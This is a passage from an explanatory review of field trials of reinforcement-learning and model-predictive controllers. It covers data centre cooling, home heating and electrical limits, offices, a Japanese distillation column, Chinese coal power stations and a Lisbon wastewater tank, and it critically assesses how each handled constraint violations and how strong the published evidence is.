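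- TSRL, the offline RL method whose time-reversal symmetry Zhan and colleagues later adapted;
- TESLA, their own system.

Each ran for 12 hours at each of three levels of server load.

| Controller | Time above 22 °C (idle / medium / high load) | Cooling energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setpoint | 0% / 0% / 0% | 24.8 / 26.4 / 28.7 |
| Google-style MPC | 24.0% / 22.1% / 25.0% | 11.9 / 19.4 / 22.7 |
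| TSRL | 40.4% / 23.2% / 16.9% | 12.6 / 18.6 / 20.2 |
| TESLA | 0% / 0% / 0% | 23.5 / 23.8 / 24.3 |

The MPC failed because it aimed at the limit. When its setpoint was above the temperature of the incoming air, the air conditioner's own controller nearly stopped the compressor, and the cold aisle warmed faster than the MPC could correct. A lack of varied data can't explain the violations, because the team had swept the setpoint between 20 and 35 °C for a month, changing it by half a degree every five minutes, and trained TSRL on the same data as TESLA.

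TESLA also uses linear predictions, but it adds a margin based on its prediction errors over the past day and a penalty for setpoints that would stop the compressor. If it finds no permitted setpoint, it uses 20 °C, the lowest setting. These protections eliminated most of the apparent savings. When the servers were idle, TESLA used about twice as much energy as the MPC, which had kept its consumption low by letting the aisle overheat.

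The comparison differs from the Google trial. Google's controller adjusted dozens of fans and valves directly and aimed at a target below the limit, while the version in the comparison adjusted one setpoint on a machine that could almost switch itself off. Geng and colleagues also built the competing versions themselves. Zhan and colleagues found no violations by their newer method in six-hour runs at three loads on their own testbed, although two other RL methods violated the same 22 °C limit. Still, the results show that neither a model fitted to varied data nor time-reversal symmetry is enough by itself to prevent violations. The controller also needs a margin for its errors, which in both production trials came from the gap between the usual temperature and the limit.

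### Newer systems and company claims

Few results from live data centres have been published so far. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

The largest claim comes from Meta. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that an RL program has set the airflow in one of the company's data center regions since 2021. Meta trained it in a physics-based simulator that starts from real historical conditions. The company reports that the program cut supply fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, and that temperatures "never went out of spec". The last claim is plausible because the permitted range is wide, at 18 to 30 °C and 13 to 80% relative humidity. But outsiders can't check it, because Meta supports it with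 a temperature chart and doesn't give the number of sensors, the hours covered or how close temperatures came to a limit.

Other projects have not reached that stage. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, describes plans to move its controllers to a physical testbed and then to "shadow mode", where they calculate commands without applying them. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses counterfactual evaluation, which estimates from records what different settings would have done. According to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*, the two companies announced a joint trial for July 2026, but there were no results at the time of the announcement.

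The most precise compliance figure from 2026 comes from a simulation. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports energy savings of up to 4.09% and 100% compliance with limits of 18 to 27 °C and 30 to 60% relative humidity at the servers' air inlets. The controllers ran in a digital twin, a simulation calibrated to a real data center's records, although the abstract describes case studies on that data center's cooling system.

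The twin reproduces the cooling plant's total power to within 1.9% on average. The published accuracy table covers power, cooling load and return air and water temperatures, but not inlet temperature or humidity, the two quantities with limits. The researchers also discarded every candidate policy that violated a limit in the twin before evaluating the rest in the same twin, so full compliance was almost guaranteed. An error in the simulated inlet temperature would affect both the selection and the final test, and only measurements at the real servers could reveal it.

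## Comfort and electrical limits in homes and offices

The occupants of a home can be uncomfortable even when the controller stays within its limits. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) may be the first field comparison of RL and MPC in an occupied house. Each method ran the heating of a house in Indiana for about a month. In the same house, *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (Pergantis, Reyes Premer and colleagues, 2024) tested an electrical limit, the current at which a circuit breaker cuts off the power.

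### One Indiana house in two winters

The house is a detached 208-square-metre building from the 1920s. A heat pump warms its air, and electric heating elements switch on when the heat pump can't keep up. The elements use about two and a half times as much electricity as the heat pump to produce the same heat.

The residents wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6:00 and 20 °C for the rest of the day. Once an hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a setpoint, rounded to the nearest half degree. The heat pump ran under its own controls.

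Both controllers penalized every degree of difference from the preferred temperature rather than using a comfort band. The only hard limit on cold was an action constraint that blocked setpoints below 17 °C. This was 3 degrees below the daytime preference, so it protected the house from dangerous cold but allowed a good deal of discomfort.

The MPC used a thermal model that the researchers had fitted once, to records from late 2022. It minimized

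$$w_d\,\max_k u_k + \Delta t \sum_k \Big[\, w_e\,u_k + w_c\,\big|T_k - T_k^{\text{pref}}\big| \,\Big]$$

where $u_k$ is the electrical power in hour $k$, $T_k$ the indoor temperature and $T_k^{\text{pref}}$ the preferred one. The peak price $w_d$ was \$0.80 per kW and the energy price $w_e$ was \$0.15 per kWh. Every 12 hours, the program tried several values of the discomfort price $w_c$ and chose the lowest one that kept the predicted average PPD below 10%. Hand-tuned factors then raised this price by 10% for the day and cut it by 80% for the night.

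The RL program, Ibex-RL, is a modified version of Gnu-RL, which had already run in a commercial building. Mulayim and colleagues had planned to use Gnu-RL but found it unworkable in the house. Like the MPC, Ibex-RL plans 24 hours ahead with a thermal model, but it also keeps learning. Before the trial, it learned from a month of records to imitate the existing thermostat. Every midnight during the trial, it adjusted the model to fit the day's temperatures and adjusted the weights in its planning cost to increase the reward. The reward had the same form as the MPC's cost, with $w_c$ fixed at \$3 per degree-hour.

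The MPC alternated with the existing control in the winter of 2022–23, and RL ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The table covers only days when one controller ran for at least 20 hours. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Existing control | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analyzed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Saving at equal outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
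| Saving at equal indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Mean indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Mean PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Highest PPD | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% |

### What the colder rooms contributed to the savings

To separate the energy saved by colder rooms from the energy saved by more efficient operation, the researchers fitted each controller's daily electricity use $E$ with a straight line in two ways:

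$$E \approx \beta\,(x - x_0)$$

The three controllers have different slopes $\beta$ but share the value $x_0$ at which the need for heating ends. A controller's saving is one minus the ratio of its slope to the baseline's. In the first version, $x$ is the day's average outdoor temperature, and the saving includes all the energy saved by letting the house cool. In the second, $x$ is the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature, which excludes that energy from the saving.

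The second set of lines shows how much of each saving came from colder rooms. On a day when it is 0 °C outside, if each controller kept the house at its average temperature from the trial, the existing control would use 51.6 kWh and RL would use 40.0 kWh, a saving of 11.6 kWh. At RL's average of 18.3 °C, the existing control would use 43.5 kWh, so colder rooms account for 8.1 kWh, or 70%, of RL's saving. For the MPC, they account for 4.1 of 9.4 kWh, or 43%. At −10 °C, the shares fall to about 52% and 27%, because lowering the indoor temperature by a degree saves the same amount of energy in any weather, while the rest of the saving grows as it gets colder outside.

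Part of the remaining saving came from using less backup heat. On one cold day, the existing control switched it on three times, while the other controllers each did so only once. RL used the least electricity that day, 79.4 kWh against 85 kWh for the MPC, but it kept the house one to two degrees below the residents' preferred temperature.

The results don't establish whether RL or MPC performs better. At equal outdoor temperature, RL is 2.8 percentage points ahead, but the confidence interval runs from 25 points ahead to almost 20 points behind. At equal indoor–outdoor temperature difference, MPC is 3.2 points ahead, and the interval again includes zero.

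These intervals reflect only the variation between days, not changes to the house between the two winters, and there was at least one such change. For their test in the winter of 2023–24, Pergantis and colleagues changed the heat pump's settings so that it used less backup heat while defrosting. The comparison doesn't mention the new settings, but if they were still in place in 2025, RL had an advantage that the MPC and the baseline had lacked.

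### Three discomfort reports

The residents could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times under RL, on the second day and on 13 and 15 February. The paper mentions no such reports under the MPC, but the MPC test was two years earlier, and different people may have been living in the house.

On both February occasions, the setpoint and the measured temperature were 18 °C, as the residents had requested for that hour. They had requested 18 °C only between midnight and 6:00, so they were presumably awake and found a temperature meant for sleeping too cold. Because the temperature matched their written preference, a count of violations would have missed both reports.

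With clothing and activity held constant, PPD depended only on the indoor temperature, so RL's higher PPD simply means the house was colder. The MPC's average PPD was 9.9%, just below its target limit of 10%.

The first report describes a cold start. RL was first trained to imitate the thermostat, which was meant to make it behave safely, if imperfectly, from the first hour. But the thermostat's setpoint had hardly changed in the training records, so the records, like BCOOLER's early data, contained little information about the effects of commands. They also contained little information about how much a deviation matters, and after this training the weight on temperature in RL's planning cost was close to zero. The researchers had the program update itself every two hours on the first day, and the weight rose to about one. It continued to rise slowly for the rest of the month.

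The discomfort price in RL's reward probably does not explain the low temperatures in very cold weather, although Mulayim and colleagues attribute them to it. According to RL's fitted line in their data, keeping the house one degree warmer takes 4.7 kWh a day, which costs about \$0.70. Even if the extra warmth required the first stage of backup heat, the higher peak would add only about \$8. The reward's penalty for a day spent one degree too cold is \$72, so a program that maximized this reward would have kept the house close to the preferred temperature.

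However, the controller made its hourly plans by minimizing a separate objective function, and the reward affected them only by gradually adjusting that function's weights. Most of the weights were still changing when the trial ended, so the controller may never have reached the balance its designers specified in the reward. The discomfort penalty in an adaptive controller's reward is therefore a poor guide to the controller's behavior in the first month.

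### When a command and its result don't match

The RL controller planned heating power in kilowatts, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures. The researchers therefore sent the temperature planned for the next hour as the setpoint, and did the same for the MPC. This assumes that the heat pump will reach the setpoint using about the planned power.

The heat pump often didn't track its setpoint accurately. The controllers measured the temperature in the return-air duct, where air from the whole house mixes, while the thermostat used a coarser sensor elsewhere. When the thermostat's sensor reached the setpoint first, the heat pump stopped early and used less energy than planned. Pergantis and colleagues had also found that this heat pump settles about half a degree below its setpoint, so a planned temperature of 19.6 °C becomes a setpoint of 19.5 °C and may end up as 19 °C. Their controller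 included this offset in its model. Ibex-RL and the MPC in the comparison assumed accurate tracking, which may explain some of the low indoor temperatures.

These mismatches also distorted what RL learned. By the end of the trial, its model implied that sunshine cools the house.

Lost commands are a greater risk for a program that learns. Suppose RL sends a setpoint that should add 5 kW of heat for an hour, which in its initial model makes the house about 0.9 °C warmer than it would be without heating. If the connection to the thermostat fails, the heating doesn't come on. An MPC with a fixed model loses an hour of heating and tries again. RL loses the hour too, but if its log shows the command as carried out, one of the 24 hourly records in its midnight update shows 5 kW of heat having no effect. The updated model then underestimates the effect of heating, and this error affects later plans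 even when the connection works.

Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and discarding any hour in which it differs from the command. This check would catch a lost message but not a heat pump that receives the setpoint and stops early. They present it as a lesson from the trial and don't report how many false records had entered the training data. Connection and measurement faults interrupted RL five times, for about seven days in total.

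Similar faults occurred in a commercial test building where Wang and Dong (2024) compared soft actor-critic, one of the algorithms from the Brussels study, with a data-driven predictive controller. According to Mulayim and colleagues, RL saved 48% of the energy and the predictive controller saved over 50%. Communication errors, rather than the algorithms, often caused the controllers to fail.

### Keeping a house below 100 amperes

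Older American houses often have electrical panels rated for 100 amperes (A), but the electrical code requires 200 A for an all-electric house like the one in Indiana. An upgrade costs about \$2,000 to \$10,000. Pergantis and colleagues tested whether software could keep the house's total current below 100 A. The test ran for 31 days from 25 December 2023, with outdoor temperatures down to −20 °C.

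The electrical limit can be defined more precisely than comfort limits because it depends on how the breaker works. Current heats the breaker, which trips when it gets too hot, so both the size and the duration of the current matter. A typical 100 A breaker withstands 115 A for up to five minutes but may trip after three hours or more at 80 A. The researchers therefore aimed to keep the current below 115 A at all times, below 100 A whenever possible, and below 80 A in normal operation.

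High currents in this house came mainly from backup heat coinciding with other loads. The backup heat has three stages, which draw 40, 60 and 80 A. It runs in very cold weather and while the heat pump defrosts. During a defrost, the heat pump briefly takes heat out of the house to melt the ice on its outdoor unit, and the backup heat keeps the air from blowing cold. If a defrost uses the third stage while the water heater (19 A), the compressor (7 A) and 15 A of other appliances are on, the total is 121 A.

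The control system had two levels:

- **Planning.** Every five minutes, an MPC planned the next 12 hours and chose setpoints for the heat pump and the water heater.
- **Reacting.** Every 30 seconds, a set of simple rules checked the measured current. If it was too high, or if a defrost seemed close, the rules switched off the water heater or lowered the heat pump's setpoint.

The planning level allowed for several kinds of forecast error. Showers are hard to predict, so it compared the past eight hours of hot-water use with the previous 30 days and used the eight most similar days as possible futures. It then searched for one next command that suited all eight. It assumed that the appliances it didn't control would draw a current that they exceed only 1% of the time at that hour. It also assumed 1 to 1.5 standard deviations less heat from sunlight and people than forecast.

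Even so, the researchers made the current limit in the plan a soft constraint. A hard constraint had often left the MPC with no solution, so they replaced it with a penalty of a million dollars per ampere on the worst predicted overload.

The reacting level had to anticipate defrosts, which the heat pump starts on its own. As ice builds up, the air coming out of the heat pump gets cooler. When the rules predicted that this air would become cooler than the air returning from the rooms, they switched off the water heater in advance. The final version predicted every defrost but also produced some false alarms.

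The current exceeded 100 A in only one five-minute step, reaching 104 A when a Wi-Fi delay left the water heater on during a defrost. This overload was too small and too short to trip the breaker, according to its trip curve. But both levels of control relied on the internet connections of the thermostat and the water heater, so a longer outage could have disabled them together. Pergantis and colleagues suggest a wired connection or a safe default for such cases.

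Some of the protection reduced comfort. Four times, the water heater was off during back-to-back showers and the water fell below 36.6 °C, for a total of four minutes. From 15 January, the system preheated the tank twice a day, which reduced the problem but didn't end it. The residents reported no discomfort in periodic surveys, and the house averaged 19.8 °C, compared with 20.2 °C the winter before.

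The trial had no direct benchmark, so the comparison uses data from the previous winter, when the house had no current control. The current was above 100 A for about 70 minutes that winter, and three of the peaks would probably have tripped even a new breaker. The earlier winter was also milder and fewer people lived in the house, which made the current easier to limit. The researchers had to calculate part of the earlier current because the water heater had been running in a more efficient mode.

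The new defrost settings make the comparison harder to interpret. In the earlier winter, every defrost used the second or third stage of backup heat. For the trial, the researchers changed a menu setting so that defrosts used only the first stage whenever it was warmer than −9.4 °C outside. In the example above, this change alone lowers the peak from 121 to 81 A. One peak of over 120 A in the earlier winter came from a defrost on a mild day, and the new setting would probably have prevented it without any optimizer. Measuring how much the two control levels added would require a run with the new setting and no optimizer.

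The house also had two 200 A panels, so 104 A could not have tripped a breaker. This was a sensible precaution for a first test, but it means the trial doesn't show how a household copes when the breaker trips, only how well the software tracked a 100 A limit.

A second trial used a similar design in a California house, where the controller managed a car charger, an air conditioner, a dryer and a dishwasher. In *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, Pritoni, Kim and colleagues describe a lower control level that reacts within a second, compared with 30 seconds in Indiana. In their preliminary results, the house's current stayed below the panel's capacity throughout, but they report neither that capacity nor the highest current.

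### Comfort results from other trials

By Mulayim and colleagues' count, RL had controlled homes for only 43 days in published trials before the Indiana comparison. Thirty-five of those days were in NEST, a research building with apartments in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) controlled a floor-heating valve there for 5 days and saved 27% of the energy. Montazeri and colleagues (2025) controlled ceiling panels for 30 days and saved 26 to 32%. The overview reports no loss of comfort but gives no room temperatures, and these explained much of the saving in Indiana.

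*Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022) also trained its RL agents on data from a NEST apartment. The reward penalized 1 kW of power as much as a temperature half a degree outside the comfort bounds, a weighting the paper calls a rule of thumb.

In an experiment in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), RL reduced measured temperature violations from the baseline's 1.04 K h a day to 0.07, and cut the load on the cooling coil by about 31%. Comfort and energy could improve together because the controller cooled with outdoor air, which the coil doesn't have to chill. At first, it also cooled the room more than necessary. Retraining its model on newer data about the heat given off inside the room brought the temperature up close to its limit, which saved energy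 by removing most of the unintended margin.

A heating controller can't prevent every violation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) ran an RL controller in an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every 30 minutes, the controller set the heating water temperature and opened or closed the valve for each of seven zones.

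The abstract reports that temperatures stayed within the comfort limits, but the results section shows that they often approached or exceeded the upper limit. The clear violations were below 1 °C and occurred only in a bathroom and dressing area. The paper attributes the high temperatures to sunlight, which is reasonable because the valves in the warm zones were closed at the time. No heating command could have cooled those rooms, although less heating earlier in the day might have helped, since a warm floor gives off heat for hours.

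The mild weather left the lower limit almost untested. In a simulation of a whole winter, the same program let one bedroom fall up to 2 °C below its limit. The reward may have contributed, because it averages the violation across all zones. If one of seven bedrooms and living areas is 2 °C too cold and the others are within their limits, the average is only 0.29 °C. Energy also made up three quarters of the reward's weight.

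Commands also got lost in Madrid because the valve relays were in a metal cabinet that weakened the Wi-Fi signal. A relay that lost its connection could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next command, half an hour later. The program didn't learn during the trial, so these faults couldn't corrupt it. But Manjavacas and colleagues propose retraining it on data from the house, and that data would need the same check as in Indiana. Residents also changed the thermostats when the slow floor heating didn't respond at once, which made the program's effect harder to isolate, and there was no baseline run in the house.

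*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an RL program at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a 60-square-metre office with heated mannequins as occupants. During working hours, the program could choose among four commands, each combining an outdoor-air damper opening of 20% or 100% with a chilled-water temperature of 6.7 or 10 °C. On a hot day, the program had a way to prevent a violation but didn't use it.

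On mild days, the program opened the damper and used the warmer 10 °C water, which saved 16.8%. On the hot day, neither outdoor air nor the 10 °C water could cool the room. The program should have switched to 6.7 °C water but didn't, and a safety rule made the switch after an hour. Guo and colleagues suspect the program failed because the four days of weather used in training included too little heat and the simulator rarely produced a room already above its setpoint.

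The 16.8% figure covers seven mild days under RL and excludes the two hot days, when RL had hardly any advantage and the temperature limit was hardest to meet.

The longest of these trials was in another building at the laboratory. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports 104 days of MPC between 2020 and 2025 on two floors with about 6,000 square metres of working offices. The temperature bounds were soft, but the limits on supply-air temperature and the minimum supply of outdoor air were hard.

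The MPC cut energy use by 40 to 45% in the first two rounds of tests. In July 2025, it ran mostly unattended with a slightly lower weight on the temperature bounds. It used less energy than before, partly because of milder weather, and nobody complained. This is some evidence that the earlier weight was higher than the occupants needed, but the test lasted only 11 days, and people in a shared office may not report every discomfort.

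Equipment faults were a bigger problem than the weight. By March 2025, one of the building's four rooftop cooling units had no working compressor and another had lost half its capacity, but the MPC still planned as if it had full cooling. After a warm day, the researchers changed the program's cooling limits to match the broken units. The following night, the MPC ran the fans to cool the building with outdoor air, which made some zones too cold but reduced discomfort at midday. Zanetti and colleagues make clear that the controller adjusted only after people had noticed the fault and entered the new limits, although Pritoni and colleagues say it adjusted "autonomously".

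During an earlier test, the building's operators closed the outdoor-air dampers to keep out wildfire smoke. The MPC kept planning with outdoor air that was no longer available, could not meet its hard constraint on the minimum outdoor-air supply, and malfunctioned. The researchers added a wildfire mode that sets both the minimum and maximum supply to zero.

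## Limits in chemical works, power stations and water treatment

In an industrial plant, harm often increases suddenly when a limit is crossed, whereas discomfort in a room grows gradually as the temperature moves past its limit. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (Filipe, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) describes a tank in Lisbon that holds wastewater between two stages of treatment. The level has to stay above 2.5 meters to protect the pumps. A level just below 7.2 meters does no harm, but at 7.2 meters an alarm sends part of the incoming wastewater past some of the treatment to the plant's outlet, which releases pollutants. At 8 meters, the tank overflows.

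Chemical works and power stations have similar thresholds. A product just outside its specification can't ship, and a unit that crosses a protective limit trips, or shuts down automatically. A running average such as the Kelvin-hour budget is poorly suited to these limits because one short violation can cause most of the damage.

### How industrial MPC ranks its limits

Oil refiners adopted MPC decades before building operators did. Qin and Badgwell (2003) surveyed vendors and counted more than 4,600 industrial applications of MPC by the end of 1999. About two thirds of those whose industry was known were in refining.

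Every product in the survey treated limits on the range and speed of a command as hard. Only three offered hard limits on measurements, which Qin and Badgwell warn can make some plants unstable. This can happen when a measurement first moves the wrong way. Cold water entering a boiler, for example, collapses steam bubbles, so the water level drops before it rises. A program that must prevent any dip below the minimum might cut the water supply, which keeps the level up briefly but then makes the shortage worse.

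When a disturbance makes it impossible to meet all the limits, soft constraints with the usual squared penalties spread the violation over all of them, including the most important. In the late 1980s, vendors therefore began to rank limits by priority. Two products from the French company Adersa drop the lowest-ranked limits when no solution satisfies all of them. DMC-plus, from Aspen Technology, ranks the plant's measurements when it calculates where the plant should settle. It optimizes the most important ones first, then fixes that result and uses the remaining freedom to optimize the next rank.

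### Three limits and one steam valve

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program controls the steam flow $u$ to a distillation column, in tonnes an hour. More steam makes the product purer but raises the pressure. On a rainy day, the model predicts

$$\text{pressure} = 3.0 + 0.2\,u \text{ bar}, \qquad \text{impurity} = 3.0 - 0.25\,u \text{ percent}$$

The limits, from most to least important, are:

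1. Pressure of at most 4.8 bar, which allows up to 9 tonnes of steam.
2. Impurity of at most 0.5%, which requires at least 10 tonnes.
3. Steam use of at most 8 tonnes.

On a dry day, the impurity is half a percentage point lower and 8 tonnes satisfies all three limits, but in the rain no steam flow does. The program first minimizes the pressure violation, which is zero for any flow up to 9 tonnes. Within that range, 9 tonnes gives the lowest impurity, 0.75%, so the program sets the flow to 9 tonnes and exceeds the steam limit by 1 tonne.

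| Method | Steam (t/h) | Pressure (bar) | Impurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked limits | 9.00 | 4.80 | 0.75 |
| Squared penalties | 9.08 | 4.82 | 0.73 |

The second row measures each violation by the change in steam that would remove it, and weights pressure, impurity and steam at 100, 10 and 1. Even with pressure weighted ten times as heavily as impurity, the program exceeds the pressure limit slightly to make the product slightly purer.

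Dropping a limit completely is cruder than minimizing its violation. In the example, the program would have to drop both the steam limit and the purity limit. If its objective were only to save steam, it would turn the steam down and ruin the product. A program that drops limits therefore also needs a purity target in its objective.

Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001), in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, developed a faster way to find the smallest violations when limits are ranked by priority. Their method calculates penalty weights in advance that reproduce the ranking in every situation the model covers, so the controller needs only one extra optimization during operation instead of one for each rank. They warn that choosing such weights by hand is difficult and may be impossible.

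They tested the method on a simulated refinery column that separates gasoline from diesel. The ranking followed the value of the products. Gasoline came before diesel, and a high production rate came before saving energy. Physical limits were outside the ranking, and the program could never relax them.

A strict ranking of limits can produce absurd trade-offs. In an example that Vada and colleagues use to define strict ranking, violations of 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000 count as better than violations of 0.10, 0.011 and 0. The violation of the second limit falls by only 0.001, while that of the third rises from 0 to 10,000. Engineers can avoid this by giving several limits the same rank or by using ordinary penalties for the less important ones.

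Ranking also assumes that a smaller violation is always better, which isn't true when harm increases only at certain thresholds. If the column's product can't ship at 0.75% impurity and the plant can't blend it with a purer batch, the ninth tonne of steam is wasted. It would be better to stay at 8 tonnes and send the product back for another pass.

### Why interlocks and relief valves stay outside the optimizer

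A controller that ranks its limits deliberately breaks lower-ranked ones when it can't meet them all, and it keeps the others only if its predictions and measurements are right. Plants therefore have separate protection against explosions, fires and leaks. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a condition isn't met. A relief valve is simpler, with a spring that holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open.

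Sensor error is one reason for the separation. Qin and Badgwell found that most MPC products noticed a failed sensor only when its reading passed preset limits, so a slow drift within the normal range went undetected. As with BCOOLER's 47 °F setpoint, such an error could hide a violation. If the column's pressure sensor reads 0.2 bar too low, the program sends 10 tonnes of steam and the real pressure reaches 5.0 bar. A safety margin would absorb a small error, but protection against a large one requires a device that doesn't depend on this sensor.

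The optimizer may also be off when the plant most needs protection. If a critical measurement fails, DMC-plus and a competing product from Honeywell shut down immediately. If a less important one fails, they substitute the model's prediction for the missing reading, so nothing corrects the model if it is wrong. DMC-plus also switches off when, after a large disturbance, it cannot stop a measurement, such as a tank level, from steadily rising or falling.

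Testing can't replace independent protection either. Engineers usually simulate violations of the major limits before they connect an MPC program, but Qin and Badgwell note that even thorough simulation rarely covers every scenario.

Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) published case sheets in 2021 that apply the same principle to machine learning in plants. In these cases, interlocks and alarms are independent of the learned program, and an outside mechanism can overwrite its commands. One of the systems, from the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, must also warn operators when the plant enters conditions that its training didn't cover. FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* links these checks to the hazard studies that plants already carry out, in which engineers examine how equipment can fail.

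Independent protection makes a plant safer, but it also makes it harder to judge the controller from the plant's accident record. If an interlock stops a dangerous command, no accident occurs even though the controller has failed. A report on a learned controller therefore needs to include how often the interlocks acted.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

In January 2022, an RL program began controlling two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR and became part of ENEOS Materials that April. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Steam and waste heat from other processes heat the column.

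The program had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control hadn't managed this. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators had adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The RL program set the valves without a PID loop in between, so it had more direct control than the supervisory programs in most buildings.

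Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that built the program, describes how it reached the plant:

- **Training.** The program learned in a simulator of the plant. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written by a Yokogawa vice president, puts the training at about 30 trials.
- **Checking.** Engineers compared its commands with past and live plant data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with them.
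- **Advising.** For six months, according to Control Global, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted.
- **Controlling.** The program then sent its own commands within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the program and return to normal control.

The first continuous run lasted 35 days and ended when the plant closed for scheduled maintenance. Yokogawa reports that all of the product met its specification. At a 2026 conference, a manager from ENEOS Materials added that nobody had needed to take over manually. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the program, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

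The vice president acknowledges in the article that manual control also met the specification, apart from occasional brief upsets. If these upsets came at random about once a month, a 35-day run would have a 31% chance of producing no off-spec product by luck, so the longer record is more important. By 2026, the program had been in routine use for more than four years, and the ENEOS Materials manager reported no "model-related problems". That wording does not cover any trouble that the company blamed on a sensor, a valve or the weather.

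None of these accounts gives the number of constraint violations. Plant staff told Yokogawa that the level stays within 5% of its target and that they want to narrow this to 2%. They didn't say how often it moves outside the 5% range, and neither company reports how many times an alarm sounded or an interlock activated.

Yokogawa (2023) announced a 40% reduction in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, so the column's total steam use may have fallen by much less.

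The same announcement calls the program robust because the "same AI control model" could stay in use after maintenance work had modified the plant. But according to Yokogawa's later account, a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after that maintenance. Both statements can be true if the old version would have worked but the engineers chose to replace it. In that case, most of the first year's record comes from the new version and isn't direct evidence that the original could handle a modified plant.

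All the evidence on performance comes from the supplier, which now sells the program as a service, and from its customer. Control Global's article is sponsored coverage of a Yokogawa conference. FDMA's sheet is an official source, but it describes the design at the stage when operators still made every decision. Four years of routine use is good evidence that the customer finds the program worth keeping, but weaker evidence that the column stayed within its limits, because nobody outside the two companies can check how often it crossed them.

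### Coal-fired power stations in China

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, report the use of offline RL at four large coal-fired power stations. DeepThermal only gives advice. A screen shows the current value of each control beside a recommended one, and an operator decides whether to make the change. In the offline RL trial that Zhan later led in two Chinese server rooms, the program sent its own commands.

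The aim is to burn the coal more completely. Mills grind it to powder, and fans blow the powder and air into the furnace at 20 to 48 points. The program uses readings from more than 700 sensors and recommends settings for 70 to 100 controls, such as air valves. The unit must also meet electricity demand and keep steam temperature and pressure within limits. Furnace pressure must stay below that of the surrounding air so that hot gas doesn't leak out.

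Zhan and colleagues turn limits such as load, furnace pressure and temperature into costs and add them up with weights set by experts. The policy must keep the expected total, discounted over time, below a threshold. Unlike a ranking, this lets a smaller violation of one limit make up for a larger violation of another. Nitrogen oxides, a pollutant, are part of the reward, with a weight of 20% against 80% for combustion efficiency, so a large enough gain in efficiency can make up for more pollution.

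Because experiments on a power station are dangerous, the program learned from one to two years of records and from a simulator fitted to them. Two checks limit its trust in the simulator. It discards a simulated step if small random changes to the inputs alter the prediction too much. If a step passes this test but rarely resembles anything in the records, its reward becomes

$$\hat r = \frac{r}{1 + \max(0,\; \kappa\,(l - p))}$$

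where $p$ measures how common such steps are in the records, $l$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 5$ and a shortfall of 0.2, the reward is halved. This discourages unfamiliar commands, but it leaves their predicted violations unchanged. If the simulator underestimates the furnace pressure after an unusual command, the cost stays too low.

The published field results come from six tests at two of the stations. In each test, operators followed the recommendations for one to two hours, and the researchers compared the results with the values at the start. The peak gain in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points across the tests. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, and nitrogen oxides before the exhaust treatment fell by about 8%. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percentage point saves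 a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

These published measurements cover nine hours at most and include no comparison period without the program. Each gain is based on the highest value during a test, and chance variation alone would push that value above the starting value. The operators also knew a test was under way and may have paid closer attention than usual.

Zhan and colleagues state that the system "ensures safe operation" and that it passed acceptance checks by industry experts. They give no data on furnace pressure, steam temperature or load during the tests, and don't report how often operators rejected a recommendation. The only published results on staying within a constraint come from a simulated running robot with a limit on the force in its joints. Even a perfect safety record at the power stations would reflect both the policy and the operators, who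 could reject bad recommendations.

### Pumping and treating water

Filipe and colleagues tested their RL program for the tank in Lisbon only in simulation. They took inflow data from separate periods in the plant's records, 90 days in total, and replayed it in a model learned from data, where the program controlled the simulated pumps. The abstract reports 16.7% less electricity and 97% fewer alarms for "a real case-study during 90 days", which readers could easily mistake for a field trial.

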